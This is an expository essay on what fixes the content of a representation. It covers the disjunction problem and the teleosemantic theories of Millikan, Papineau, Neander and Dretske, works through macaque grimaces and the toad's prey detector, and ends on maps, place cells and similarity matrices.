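# What fixes the content of a representation: internal structure, evolutionary history or social context

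## What it means to ask what fixes a representation's content

A representation is a state or signal that is about something. Examples include beliefs, maps and alarm calls, and many scientists would add patterns of firing in a brain and units in a trained neural network. A theory of content aims to explain what makes a representation about one thing rather than another, or about anything at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) treats these as two separate questions. Some philosophers think the internal structure of the system is enough to answer them, while others think one also has to look at its evolutionary past, what it has learned or the individuals around it.

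When a high-ranking rhesus macaque approaches a low-ranking one, the low-ranking monkey sometimes draws back its lips and silently shows its teeth, which primatologists call the silent bared-teeth display. We can ask what causes the monkey to make this face, what the face communicates to the monkeys that see it, and what the brain state behind the face represents.

The sight of a dominant animal is not enough to cause a grimace. For *Signaling Context Modulates Social Function of Silent Bared-Teeth Displays in Rhesus Macaques* (Beisner and McCowan, 2013), observers watched seven captive groups for 1,500 hours. Dominant animals approached subordinates 54,260 times, and the subordinates responded with a peaceful grimace (one that no threat had provoked) in only 3.4% of cases. Even in pairs known to use the peaceful grimace, the figure was 38.1%. Past dealings between the two animals also matter.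 According to *Context modulates signal meaning in primate communication* (Flack and de Waal, 2007), which studied the closely related pigtailed macaque, a monkey starts to give the display once it has learned from earlier conflicts with an opponent that it is likely to lose. From then on, almost all the displays between the two go from that monkey to its opponent. *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems* adds that this continues until the signaller no longer perceives itself as the weaker fighter.

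What the grimace communicates seems to depend on the context. Flack and de Waal argue that in a fight it means submission, a willingness to give way now, while in a peaceful encounter it means subordination, acceptance of a lower rank in general. Monkeys fought less than half as often, and groomed nearly three times as often, with partners with whom they exchanged peaceful grimaces as with partners with whom they exchanged grimaces only during conflict. The study was observational, so it cannot show directly that the signal improves the relationship, though Flack and de Waal checked that temperament and time spent close together do not explain the difference. Researchers also disagree about whether animal signals carry information or simply act on the receiver's nervous system. Beisner and McCowan reasonably favor information, because aggression in their groups was over thirty times as frequent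 as peaceful grimaces, and a brief effect on the nervous system could hardly hold down fighting between such infrequent signals.

None of this reveals what the brain state represents. It might represent the other animal's rank, the danger of a bite, or just a large male face at close range, or it might only be a command to the lip muscles. The meaning of the facial expression also need not come from the brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes recent work on animal signals that accepts that the sender has mental representations but does not use their content to explain what the signal means.

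The *vehicle* is the physical thing that carries content, in this case the facial movement or the pattern of neural firing. The *content* is what the representation is about, or the condition under which it is correct. If the peaceful grimace means "you outrank me", it is correct when the receiver does outrank the sender. *Misrepresentation* happens when a representation occurs but its correctness condition does not hold, as when a monkey in bad light mistakes a youngster for the top male and grimaces at it.

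One vehicle can carry different contents. Flack and de Waal claim that the grimace does, meaning one thing during conflict and another in peaceful settings. It can also take work to tell vehicles apart. Fantoni, Maglieri and Giusti (2025), in *Teeth baring as a model to understand complex facial signals*, used automatic clustering and a muscle-by-muscle coding scheme to study the bared-teeth faces of Tonkean macaques, a socially tolerant species, and found two distinct forms, one with the mouth open.

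### Why correlation is not enough

The possibility of error makes content hard to explain. Smoke means fire in the sense that where there is smoke there is fire, so if there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. But a person can think there is a fire when there is none. Many philosophers hold that a state that could not be wrong would not be a representation.

On the simplest theory, a state means whatever reliably causes it. Suppose a state in a farmer's brain means "horse". Horses cause it, but so do cows on dark nights, when a cow can look like a horse. Intuitively, the farmer who takes a cow for a horse has made a mistake. But on this theory every reliable cause is part of the content, so the state means "horse or cow at night" and is correct. The same reasoning applies to anything else that sets off the state, so the farmer can never be wrong. This is the disjunction problem, whose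 best-known statement is Jerry Fodor's, from 1984. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, works through a version with a "deceptively horsey looking cow" and concludes that the simple theory gets the meaning of practically every expression wrong.

Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, responds to the possible objection that cows are not a *reliable* cause. He argues that they are reliable once the circumstances are described in enough detail. He adds that some people make the same mistake systematically, such as always taking shrews for mice. He writes that on the simple theory, misrepresentation is "always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content".

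A similar problem arose with the monkeys. In 40 pairs, Beisner and McCowan saw the higher-ranked animal grimace at the lower-ranked one. If the grimace means "you outrank me", those were errors. But in 33 of the 40 pairs, a female was giving a peaceful grimace to a male, and males are bigger and have longer canines. Beisner and McCowan allow that they may have got the ranks wrong. They also take the pattern to support a different reading, on which the peaceful grimace acknowledges the receiver's ability to use force. On that reading, most of the 40 cases are no longer errors. The revision is reasonable because they had independent evidence for it (larger dominants received more of these grimaces). The trouble with the simple theory is that it requires such a revision every time, whatever the other evidence.

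The obvious repair is to count only causes that operate in good conditions, such as daylight and a clear view, but it is hard to define good conditions except as those in which the state is right. That definition assumes what the theory was supposed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories describes further difficulties. Even in perfect daylight, a horse causes the farmer's state by way of an image on his retina, so the theory has to explain why the state is about the horse and not the image. A question about horses can also make someone think of a horse in normal conditions when there is none nearby.

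Fodor's own solution was that a representation's content is the cause on which its other causes depend. Cows set off the farmer's horse state only because they look like horses, so if horses did not set it off, cows would not either. But horses could still set it off if cows did not, because the farmer could learn to tell the animals apart in the dark and go on recognising horses.

Cummins, whose own example is mice and shrews, doubts that the asymmetry exists. An animal causes a horsey look, and the look causes the state. If the link between look and state is broken, neither animal has any effect. If instead horses stop producing the look, because of a disfiguring disease, say, cows in the dark still set the state off. Fodor gets his result only by breaking the link between look and state when he asks about horses, and the link between animal and look when he asks about cows. Cummins admits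 that he has no conclusive argument against doing this, but he thinks that a definition so contrived no longer explains why the state means what it does.

### Functions, and how a thing can fail at one

A different approach takes its standard of success and failure from biology. The heart's function is to pump blood, while the thumping noise it makes is a by-product. It does both constantly, so regularity does not distinguish the function from the by-product.

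The *proper function* of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured its ancestors or earlier copies, and which therefore explains why the trait exists. Hearts exist today because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive to reproduce. The noise hearts make had no such effect, so it is not their function. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* defends this account for biology. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives a broader definition that also covers words, tools, customs and learned behaviour. Roughly, an item has a function if it is a copy of earlier items that did a certain thing, and exists because they did it. An item can also inherit a function from whatever produced it, if the producer performs its own function by making items of that kind. Inherited functions matter for minds because people have thoughts that nobody has had before, which therefore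 have no earlier copies.

On either definition, a trait keeps its function even when it fails to perform it. Millikan's examples are a diseased heart that cannot pump and a mating display that attracts no mate. The heart is still for pumping, which is why doctors can say that something is wrong with it. They mean "wrong" in a non-moral sense: this heart does not pump as past hearts did, and that pumping explains why hearts exist now.

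Suppose the state in the horse problem survived because it helped its owners catch horses, and that it was never useful to them when the animal was a cow. Cows on dark nights still cause the state, but they don't help explain why anyone has it, so we can call those occasions errors. *Teleosemantics* is the family of theories that make content depend on proper functions in a way like this, though they differ on whose functions count.

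Boghossian raises two objections to theories on which a state means whatever causes it when the whole system is working as it should. The first is that selection may sometimes favour mechanisms that hide the truth from their owners. The second is that facts about function are indeterminate where these theories need them to be precise. For example, they don't settle whether selection favoured a detector of horses or of horse-shaped things. Boghossian thinks these objections are close to decisive, but they may not apply to every version of teleosemantics, since not all versions take this form.

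Some philosophers also reject the historical notion of function. Cummins holds that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system, regardless of its ancestry. Millikan replies that by this standard clouds have the function of making rain, because they contribute rain to the water cycle, even though clouds are not for anything. By the same standard, a heart that cannot pump would not have the function of pumping. This second consequence is a serious drawback if the aim is to make sense of error.

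### The duplicate test

Millikan accepts that a molecule-for-molecule copy of a heart, formed by chance, would have no proper function because it would have no ancestors. If content depends on proper function, and so on history, then two things that are exactly alike inside could also differ in content.

*Internalism about content* is the view that two systems with the same internal structure must have states with the same content. *Externalism about content* is the view that content depends partly on things outside the system, so two systems with the same internal structure could have states with different content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* illustrates externalism with mosquito bites. A surgeon could make a mark on the skin that was physically identical to a mosquito bite, but it would not be one because no mosquito made it.

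Externalism allows that thoughts are in the head, even if what fixes their content is partly outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* gives the example of sunburn, which has to come from the sun but is still on the skin. Externalists can also agree that internal structure plays a large part in fixing content, and that the content of some states is wholly internal. In a 2009 poll of analytic philosophers, 51.1% accepted or leaned towards externalism and 20% internalism, with the rest choosing other answers.

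Most real cases fail this test. Beisner and McCowan note that in the most tolerant macaque species, both members of a pair bare their teeth at each other to show peaceful intentions, whereas in rhesus monkeys the lower-ranking animal almost always makes this face to the higher-ranking one. Social context could explain the difference in meaning, but an internalist can attribute it to internal structure, because rhesus monkeys and tolerant macaques have different brains. The internalist can say the same about a single monkey, whose brain is very probably in a different state when it is under attack than when it is at ease.

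### Three outside factors, and two ways for them to matter

People who say that content depends on "context" or "history" may have any of three things in mind.

One possible answer is the selection history of the lineage. Flack and de Waal think the grimace evolved in conflicts as a sign of submission and later spread to peaceful encounters. This answer leaves open how far back to look. Natural selection once favoured the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors for flight, but flippers are not for flying, so some philosophers count only recent selection.

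Another candidate is the individual's own learning. No gene can specify which member of the troop a particular monkey will lose to. The monkey has to learn this, and its grimaces depend on what it has learned.

The third is the present community, meaning who is in the group now and how they respond. How a signal's past receivers helped it to spread is part of the lineage's history, which is separate from whether anyone responds to the signal today. On Millikan's account, a grimace made by an animal alone in its cage would keep its function, just as the failed mating display does.

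These factors can lead to different answers about content even in a single mind. Cummins imagines a tribe that needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews, and a girl called Broomhilda learns to catch mice without ever having seen one. She knows that mice work in the potion and shrews do not, but she has practised only on shrews. Cummins thinks that her inner symbol nevertheless means "mouse", because the training is for catching mice. Someone who considered only the animals she had practised on would get a different answer from someone who also considered her teachers' purposes.

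Each of the three factors can matter in two ways, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. Something outside a system may *cause* a state to develop, or it may be part of *what makes* the state have the content it has. Radiation can cause cancer, but a tumour with no radiation in its past would still be cancer, because cancer is an internal condition. A mosquito bite, by contrast, has to have been caused by a mosquito. Internalists accept that evolution and upbringing shape brains. The dispute is over whether they are also part of what makes a brain state have its content.

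This limits what an experiment on upbringing can settle. If monkeys that grow up in isolation use or read faces differently, their upbringing has presumably changed their brains, which both sides expect. Likewise, a monkey that has lost thirty fights to one rival now has a different brain from a monkey that won them. The internalist holds that the fights matter only because of the traces they left, and that a brain with the same traces but no history of fights would be in a state with the same content. An externalist who ties content to learning holds that the fights are part of what makes the state about that rival, and that without them the same pattern of firing might be about another monkey, or about nothing.

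## The toad's prey detector: how proper functions assign content

Philosophers who tie content to proper functions have tested their theories mostly on frogs and toads. A toad turns towards a small thing crawling past and snaps at it, and biologists have traced much of the circuit behind this behaviour. The philosophers largely agree about the biology but disagree about what the firing in the toad's brain represents and whether that depends on the toad's ancestry.

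### What the toad's brain responds to

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues recorded from fibres in the frog's optic nerve and found some that fired when a small dark object moved through their part of the visual field. In the wild such an object is often a fly or other edible insect, and the frog snaps at it. But Allen's *A Tale of Two Froggies* describes frogs that flick their tongues at lead pellets as readily as at insects, provided the pellets pass at the right speed and distance.

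Jörg-Peter Ewert later studied prey-catching in toads in more detail. Toads turn towards "worm-like" stimuli, which have a constant width, vary in length and move along their long axis. Toads respond much less to a strip that moves at right angles to its length. Egan (2022) summarises the neural processing behind this behaviour in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*. Three kinds of cell carry signals from the retina to the midbrain, but their firing does not match the toad's behaviour. Cells whose firing does match it are in the optic tectum, a midbrain region with several maps of the visual field, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. One class of cells there, the T5.2 cells, responds to worm-like objects, and their firing makes the toad turn without further processing.

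Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, describes the wiring, following Ewert. Retinal cells of types R2 and R3 feed cells that excite T5.2, while types R3 and R4 feed TH3 cells, which inhibit it. The balance between excitation and inhibition makes T5.2 sensitive to a worm-like shape, but not to whether the worm is good to eat. Toads find the red earthworm *Eisenia foetida* distasteful, yet it sets off their T5.2 cells and they try to catch it. Brain damage can make the response much less selective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

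The detector's firing might mean "food", "fly" or "something small, dark and moving" (for the toad, "something worm-like and moving"). These interpretations all fit most of what the animals eat, but they differ over which responses count as mistakes. If the firing means "food", a toad that goes after a red earthworm has misrepresented it as food. If it means "something worm-like and moving", the toad has represented the earthworm correctly. Philosophers mostly treat the frog and the toad as a single case, and the differences between the animals don't affect the arguments.

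### Millikan: what the consumer needed

On Millikan's theory, every representation has a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which uses it to guide behaviour. Selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. In the toad, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the set of motor mechanisms that make the animal turn and snap.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the frog case, and the same steps apply to the toad. The first step is to identify the proper function of the consumer, which is the prey-catching system. Past prey-catching systems spread because they supplied their owners with food, so supplying food is the proper function of this one. The next step is to ask what had to be true on the occasions when those systems did supply food. A toad that snapped at a drifting leaf got nothing, so success required food where the toad snapped.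 That match between firing and food explains the successes, so it is the correctness condition, and the firing means that there is food there now.

The "there" comes from the map in the tectum. A cell at another point on the map would have fired for food in another direction, and the rule pairing cells with directions also held on the successful occasions. Millikan thinks all representations belong to families like this, in which a rule pairs each member with its own condition.

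Millikan calls the conditions that explain past successes "Normal", with a capital letter. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) defines a Normal condition as one of the same type as conditions that held when ancestors succeeded and that help explain why they did. A Normal condition can therefore be rare. Even if most of the ancestral toads' snaps had missed, the presence of food would still explain the ones that fed them.

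This account also rules out the retinal image as the content, which the simple causal theory could not do. Retinal images don't feed toads, so they are not what the consumer needed.

But the consumer also needed many other things, such as oxygen in the air. Defenders of Millikan reply that only conditions specific to the firing matter, and there is just as much oxygen when the cells aren't firing. A harder objection is that a frog gains nothing from a fly that carries a disease, or from a healthy fly with a crow standing next to it. Neander argued that the content would therefore have to be something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that the visual system's states could have such specific content only if the system picked up on signs of infection and crows, which it doesn't.

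This answer may not exclude "uninfected food" while keeping "food". The eye responds to size, darkness and movement. If these are good enough signs of food because most small dark moving things are edible, they may also be good enough signs of uninfected food, as long as most flies are healthy.

Paul Pietroski's objection uses invented creatures, the kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that the place is free of snorf, and the kimu have no representation of red. Yet a kimu with the mutation would walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorf, and might not recognise a snorf if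 it met one.

Millikan accepts this result. She argues that a state can represent properties that don't cause it. Otherwise no animal could represent food as food, since nutritional value is invisible. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. Avoiding snorf may explain why the species has the habit, but Pietroski's description is the one that predicts what a kimu will do next.

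### Papineau: the condition that makes the behaviour work

In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) reaches a similar answer with a general schema. A consumer responds to a representation R with behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve an end E. Let C be the condition that ensures B causes E. The producer then has the function of making R when C holds, and R represents C. In the toad, R is the T5.2 firing, B is turning and snapping, and E is getting food. Snapping gets the toad food only if food is within reach, so C is the presence of food there.

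C depends on how we choose E. Everything in a toad ultimately serves survival and reproduction, but if E were survival, C would have to include a healthy gut. Papineau therefore uses what he calls *specific functions*. A component's specific function is the most immediate effect it should produce, at the level of analysis that treats it as a single unanalysed part. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. If the blood carries no oxygen because the lungs have failed, the heart has still performed its function. By the same reasoning, a toad that catches a good worm has represented it correctly even if the toad's gut is diseased.

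It is less clear why the specific function should be to get food rather than just to get an object into the mouth, which is the immediate effect of a successful snap. If the function were just to get an object into the mouth, a lead pellet would make the firing correct. Philosophers still disagree about whether specific functions remove this kind of indeterminacy.

The schema handles two apparent counterexamples. A toad might snap at nine leaves for every worm, so that its prey detector usually fires falsely. Papineau discusses a similar case, in which monkeys give eagle alarms for clouds, and points out that a function is always an effect that helped. The false alarms are wasted effort. Fertilisation is likewise the function of sperm, even though nearly all of them die without fertilising an egg.

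The other case is success by luck. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. It gets water, but its belief has not performed its specific function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

For animals with beliefs and desires, Papineau explains desires first. A desire's content is the result that selection or learning favoured it for producing, and a belief's content is the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desire. This account is harder to apply than the account of the toad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who goes to the fridge for food relies on several beliefs, including beliefs about where the fridge is and where she is standing. Even if all of them are true, she may fail to get food because of something she has no beliefs about.

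### Neander: what the producer responds to

Neander instead looks at the system that produces the representation. On her account, sensory systems have *response functions*, which are functions of entering a certain state in response to a certain cause. The state represents the thing that the system has the function of responding to.

Selection can only favour a sensitivity that some animals have. No toad's visual system has ever been sensitive to nutritional value, because two objects that look and move alike affect it in the same way even if only one is edible. Toads with this circuit did well because worm-like things were often food, but the circuit contributed by responding to shape and movement. So its firing means that something worm-like is moving there. A toad that goes after a red earthworm has not misrepresented it, but the frog that tries to catch a hand has misrepresented the hand,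 because its visual system does not have the function of responding to hands in this way.

Since light from the worm also causes the firing, Neander needs a way to exclude the light from the content. She argues that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the worm, and not the other way round. Peter Schulte thinks this answer is consistent but gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell.

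Egan thinks the details of the toad's brain should settle the argument among teleosemanticists in Neander's favour. T5.2 cells respond selectively to a configuration of visible features. "Prey" and "toad food" describe what they respond to only loosely, since food that doesn't look like a moving worm has no effect on them. In *How Frogs See the World*, Schulte proposes testing theories by whether the contents they assign fit the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour. He argues that Millikan's theory fails this test for the frog because "frog food" leaves out being small, dark and moving, and includes being food, which the explanation doesn't need.

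Collier is less convinced. "Worm-like" is the right content for explaining how the circuit processes an image, but it doesn't explain why snapping is appropriate, since that depends on there being prey. Ewert writes about detecting prey as well as shapes. Collier proposes that a state represents whatever it has the function of *covarying* with, whether or not that thing causes it. T5.2 firing has the function of covarying with both worm-like objects and prey, so it has both contents, and each helps explain something different.

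This fits scientific practice well. The drawback is that when a toad goes after a red earthworm, the same firing is accurate about the shape but inaccurate about the prey, so there is no single answer to whether it misrepresents.

Egan accepts the content Neander assigns but denies that evolutionary history helps to explain it. To explain how a toad recognises prey, a scientist has to find the cells responsible and specify what activates them, and can do both without knowing why toads have those cells. Egan also thinks that computational theories supply their own standard of error. Suppose a mapping pairs the physical states of an adding device with numbers. If the device goes into the states for 57 and 43 and then into the state for 99, it has made a mistake, whatever its history.

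Egan's account is a serious rival to teleosemantics because it explains error by a device's present organisation and a mapping from its physical states to numbers. But if we paired the same states with other numbers, the device might be computing something else correctly, and Egan's example doesn't show what makes one mapping the right one. She also grants that explaining why a computation helps an animal see requires facts about the animal's normal environment.

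### Dretske: functions from learning

Fred Dretske started from information, saying that a state *indicates* a condition if, given certain background circumstances, the state never occurs without the condition. Indication can't be wrong, but a representation can, so Dretske said that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, because a state can fail to perform its function.

Dretske tried this out on ocean bacteria that need oxygen-free water. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their home waters is also down towards the oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet can lead them up into water with oxygen, which kills them. This is a mistake if the internal magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free water, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which did point upwards. Dretske thought selection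 did not settle which description was right, because it favoured magnets that indicated safe water *by* indicating the field.

In 1986 he proposed that learning could settle it. Suppose the smell of a predator triggers an inner state in an animal. After some bad experiences, the predator's footprints also come to trigger that state, and later so does its call. The smell, the footprints and the call have little in common except the predator. If the animal can go on learning new signs without limit, there is no fixed list of signs that the state could be about instead. Conditioning has recruited the state to indicate the predator, and that history gives the state its function. The relevant history is now the individual's own, so it might differ between two animals with the same ancestors.

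Critics disagree about whether Dretske's appeal to learning makes content determinate. It also implies, awkwardly, that inborn perceptual states can't misrepresent anything, and a toad's prey detector may well be inborn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske seems to have dropped the general requirement by 1988, while still holding that learning is necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour. On that later view, the firing of an inborn detector could represent something without its content explaining why the toad snaps. Millikan and Papineau also let learning produce functions, so one can accept that learning matters without accepting Dretske's theory.

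### Fodor's objection

Fodor attacks the step from selection to function. He supposes, knowing it is unrealistic, that in the frog's surroundings every fly is a small dark moving thing and every small dark moving thing is a fly. An ancestral frog's detector could then be described as a detector of flies or as a detector of small dark moving things. On either description, it fires on the same occasions, and the frog eats the same meals and leaves the same number of offspring. Snapping at small dark moving things was therefore as good for the frog as snapping at flies.

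Selection therefore seems to give no reason to prefer one description of the function. If content depends on function, it then depends on how we choose to describe that function, so the theory has not explained content in natural terms. The description also determines whether the detector misrepresents a passing pellet, which it does if its function is to detect flies but not if its function is to detect small dark moving things.

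One possible reply is that two things can always occur together without both contributing to fitness. Collier gives a test for this. A heart that pumped silently would have kept its owner just as fit, so selection favoured hearts only for pumping, not for thumping. The frog's case is different. If the specks had not been nutritious, snapping at them would have done no good, so being food mattered. If the flies had been large and pale, the detector would not have fired, so being small and dark mattered too. The test therefore doesn't separate food from specks, because both played a part in the frog's success.

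Neander herself pointed out this second kind of indeterminacy, which doesn't depend on Fodor's unrealistic assumption. In her example, a change in the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin lets the animal take up more oxygen, so it can climb higher and reach richer pasture, which makes it healthier and lets it have more young. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to specks, which let the frog catch them and so feed itself.

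### What the replies leave open

Millikan returned to the case in *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* (2024). Her theory and Neander's both give Fodor a definite answer by picking out one link in the chain. Millikan picks the condition that explains the consumer's success, which is food, and Neander picks the feature that the producer is sensitive to, which is the visible speck. Neither picks "fly", since a frog can live on other insects and its eye can't distinguish one order of insect from another. It is still an open question which link fixes content, and the selection history doesn't settle it because it contains both.

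Some philosophers have tried to avoid the choice. Nicholas Agar includes both properties in the content, making it "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez says the content is the natural kind that explains why the properties so often occur together, which is something like "fly". Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that existing answers to the indeterminacy problem fail, and offers an "explanation-based" version of teleosemantics instead. These proposals add to the list of candidate contents, and philosophers still don't agree on how to choose among them.

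Bergman thinks we may not need to choose. He calls a theory indeterminate if some representation meets its conditions for having more than one content. The range of possible contents can still be limited. The frog's state might be indeterminate between "food" and "small dark moving thing" even if it could not mean "Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon". Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000), also allows some unclarity about what selection has selected for, but she says it is "local, not holistic".

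This indeterminacy seems acceptable for the frog and would explain why philosophers can't agree, though it means giving up on a definite answer about the pellet. The same indeterminacy in human beliefs would be much more worrying, but Bergman has argued separately that it need not affect them.

Allen doubts that the question is well posed. He compares "food" with "food or pellet" as translations of the frog's signal. English and frog signals do different jobs, so it would be surprising if any English phrase had exactly the same content as the signal. Nothing in the frog corresponds to the word "or", because the frog doesn't use the signal to reason about alternatives. Allen would judge theories of content by the success of the sciences that use them, and he notes that scientists don't disagree about how to translate the frog's signal. Neander and Schulte also look to science, but they think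 it favours a particular answer. Allen's point is a good reason not to put too much weight on a single English word, but we can still ask whether the firing misrepresented the pellet.

### A target without a truth condition?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin make a more basic objection. They accept that selection shaped the frog's inner states to track things in the world, and that these states can fail to perform this function. But they think this directs the states at those things without giving them content. A state with content must present things as being a certain way, so that it can be true or false. A state can have the function of guiding a response to flies without having the function of representing that anything is the case. They call the difficulty of getting from such functions to content the Hard Problem of Content, and they think only creatures with certain social practices have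 states with content.

In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) find two demands in this objection. One is that states with content must be able to be true or false. They accept this demand and argue that Millikan's theory meets it. The objection assumes that teleosemantics adds a function to a natural correlation, like the one between smoke and fire. Millikan defines a different relation. The sender and receiver of a signal evolved together, and how the receiver acts determines which state of affairs the signal should match. The frog's signal is true if it occurs when there is a fly. If it occurs because of a shadow, it is false, and its falsity explains why the frog goes hungry. Smoke can't be false in this way, because nothing produces smoke so that someone can use it.

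The other demand is that a state must represent its object under some guise. A person can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, although they are the same planet. Hutto and Myin argue that selection can't supply guises, since an animal that catches a thing catches it under every description. Mann and Pain reply that Millikan explains such cases without guises, so her theory doesn't need them. This reply will satisfy only people who accept her explanation. Still, it is hard to see why the frog's signal would need a guise to misrepresent a shadow.

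The reply defends Millikan's theory better than it defends rival theories. Mann and Pain concede that Neander's and Dretske's theories can be read as adding functions to correlations, which leaves them open to the objection. Millikan's theory therefore has the best answer to Hutto and Myin, but according to Egan and Schulte it assigns the wrong content to the frog's and the toad's representations.

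The dispute may also be only about words, since both sides agree on how the frog works, what its mechanisms are for and when they fail. *Liberal Representationalism* (Artiga 2016) discusses a related argument from Tyler Burge and Michael Rescorla, who hold that for some simple states, appealing to truth conditions explains nothing that biological function and sensitivity don't already explain. If that is right about the frog, calling its signal "false" is harmless but adds nothing to the explanation.

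Mann and Pain discuss John Haugeland's example of a bird species that avoids yellow butterflies because most poisonous butterflies are yellow. The birds' yellow-detector also responds to an unusual pattern of red and green stripes, though butterflies with that pattern are generally edible. Haugeland says that we can't accuse the whole species of mistaking stripes for yellow, since a normal detector responds to those stripes. Mann and Pain reply that he hasn't ruled out functions, including those acquired through learning or culture, as a source of the further standard he wants. On Millikan's account, though, the whole species can be wrong. The detector helped past birds when the butterfly was poisonous, so its firing means "poisonous", and every bird that avoids an edible striped butterfly is wrong about poison, though not about colour.

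## Maps and similarity spaces: how far internal structure can go

Most of the theories tested on the toad explain content by what its ancestors gained or what it has learned, rather than by its present brain alone. An internalist might answer that a single detector is a poor example, because a cell that either fires or doesn't has almost no structure, so something else has to determine what its firing represents. A map has many parts, and it seems to represent a city because its parts relate to one another as the parts of the city do.

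If the station is nearer to the museum than to the harbour, on a good map the station's dot is nearer to the museum's dot than to the harbour's. Philosophers call such a match a *structural correspondence*. It requires a rule that pairs each part of the map with a thing in the world, so that two parts stand in a certain relation exactly when the things they are paired with stand in a matching one. The two relations can be of different kinds, as when differences in colour on a weather map match differences in temperature.

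Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, call accounts of this kind the most popular theories of representation in the brain. Part of their appeal is that they can explain error without referring to evolutionary history. If a map shows the museum north of the river when the museum is south of it, the map is wrong because one of its relations has no match in the city.

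### Place cells and colours

The best-known candidate for a map in the brain is in the rat's hippocampus, where neurons called *place cells* each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. In a square arena, one cell might fire only in the top-right corner and another only halfway down the left-hand side. So far each cell is just a detector, like the toad's, and a set of detectors is not yet a map. The cells aren't even arranged in the hippocampus to mirror the arena.

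Place cells become map-like because cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. When a rat is resting or asleep, its place cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes it has taken. They also fire in sequence just before it sets off, and these sequences lead to places where it has found food or can see it. The rat seems to plan its route this way, perhaps by running through several sequences and following the shortest. If so, it uses the links between cells to stand in for the distances between places.

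The philosopher Nicholas Shea imagines adding a new cell to this network, one that has never responded to any place. He thinks the new cell would represent a location purely because of its links to the other cells. An internalist would like to say the same about every cell in the network.

Colour is a second case for the internalist. Orange looks more like red than like blue, and people can judge this even though they can't say what makes red look the way it does. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a research programme that relies on comparisons because comparing two experiences is easier than describing one. Researchers ask people to rate the similarity of many pairs of colours and study the pattern of the ratings.

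Researchers can look for a similar pattern in the brain. Suppose a researcher records from two neurons while an animal looks at three colours. Red makes the first neuron fire 10 times a second and the second neuron twice. For orange the figures are 8 and 3, and for blue they are 1 and 9. Each colour is a point on a graph with one axis for each neuron, and the distance between two points measures how differently the neurons responded to those colours. For red and orange, the distance is √((10 − 8)² + (2 − 3)²), or about 2.2. The researcher calculates the distance for every pair and puts the results in a table.

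| | Red | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 2.2 | 11.4 |
| Orange | 2.2 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Blue | 11.4 | 9.2 | 0 |

This is a small *representational similarity matrix*, though its entries are distances, so a low number means two responses are alike. Real studies use many more neurons, so there are more axes, but the method is the same. With n stimuli there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, or 1,225 for 50 colours.

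The table leaves out which neuron did what. If the two neurons had swapped roles, every distance would be the same. Researchers can therefore compare a person's brain with a monkey's, with a set of colour ratings or with a language model by checking whether the pairs that are far apart in one table are also far apart in the other.

Jacobson, in *Anxiety about the internal*, quotes the neuroscientists Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini on the idea behind such comparisons. The relations among brain states can match the relations among the objects that cause them, even though a brain state can't be a replica of an object such as a chair. This match is known as *second-order isomorphism*. Jacobson doubts that it amounts to content, because similarity comes in degrees and a belief is either true or false. A commenter on her post replies that similarity can at least give conditions for accuracy.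 For example, a toddler's blocky toy aeroplane is a less accurate model of a certain aircraft than a hobbyist's is. This seems right, but as the commenter says, it requires a definite target. We can't judge the toy's accuracy without knowing which aircraft it models, so the internalist needs structure to determine the target as well.

### Four states and four places

Suppose four brain states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, represent the four corners of a square field. The distances between the states also form a square, with 1 unit between neighbours and about 1.4 across the diagonals. Which state represents which corner?

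There are 24 ways to pair four states with four corners. A pairing that preserves the distances can match *a* with any of the four corners. Its neighbour *b* must then go with one of the two corners next to that one. Because *c* is diagonally opposite *a*, only one corner fits it, and *d* takes the last. So 4 × 2 = 8 pairings preserve the distances. These eight fit equally well, even though *a* represents the north-east corner in two of them and the south-west corner in two others.

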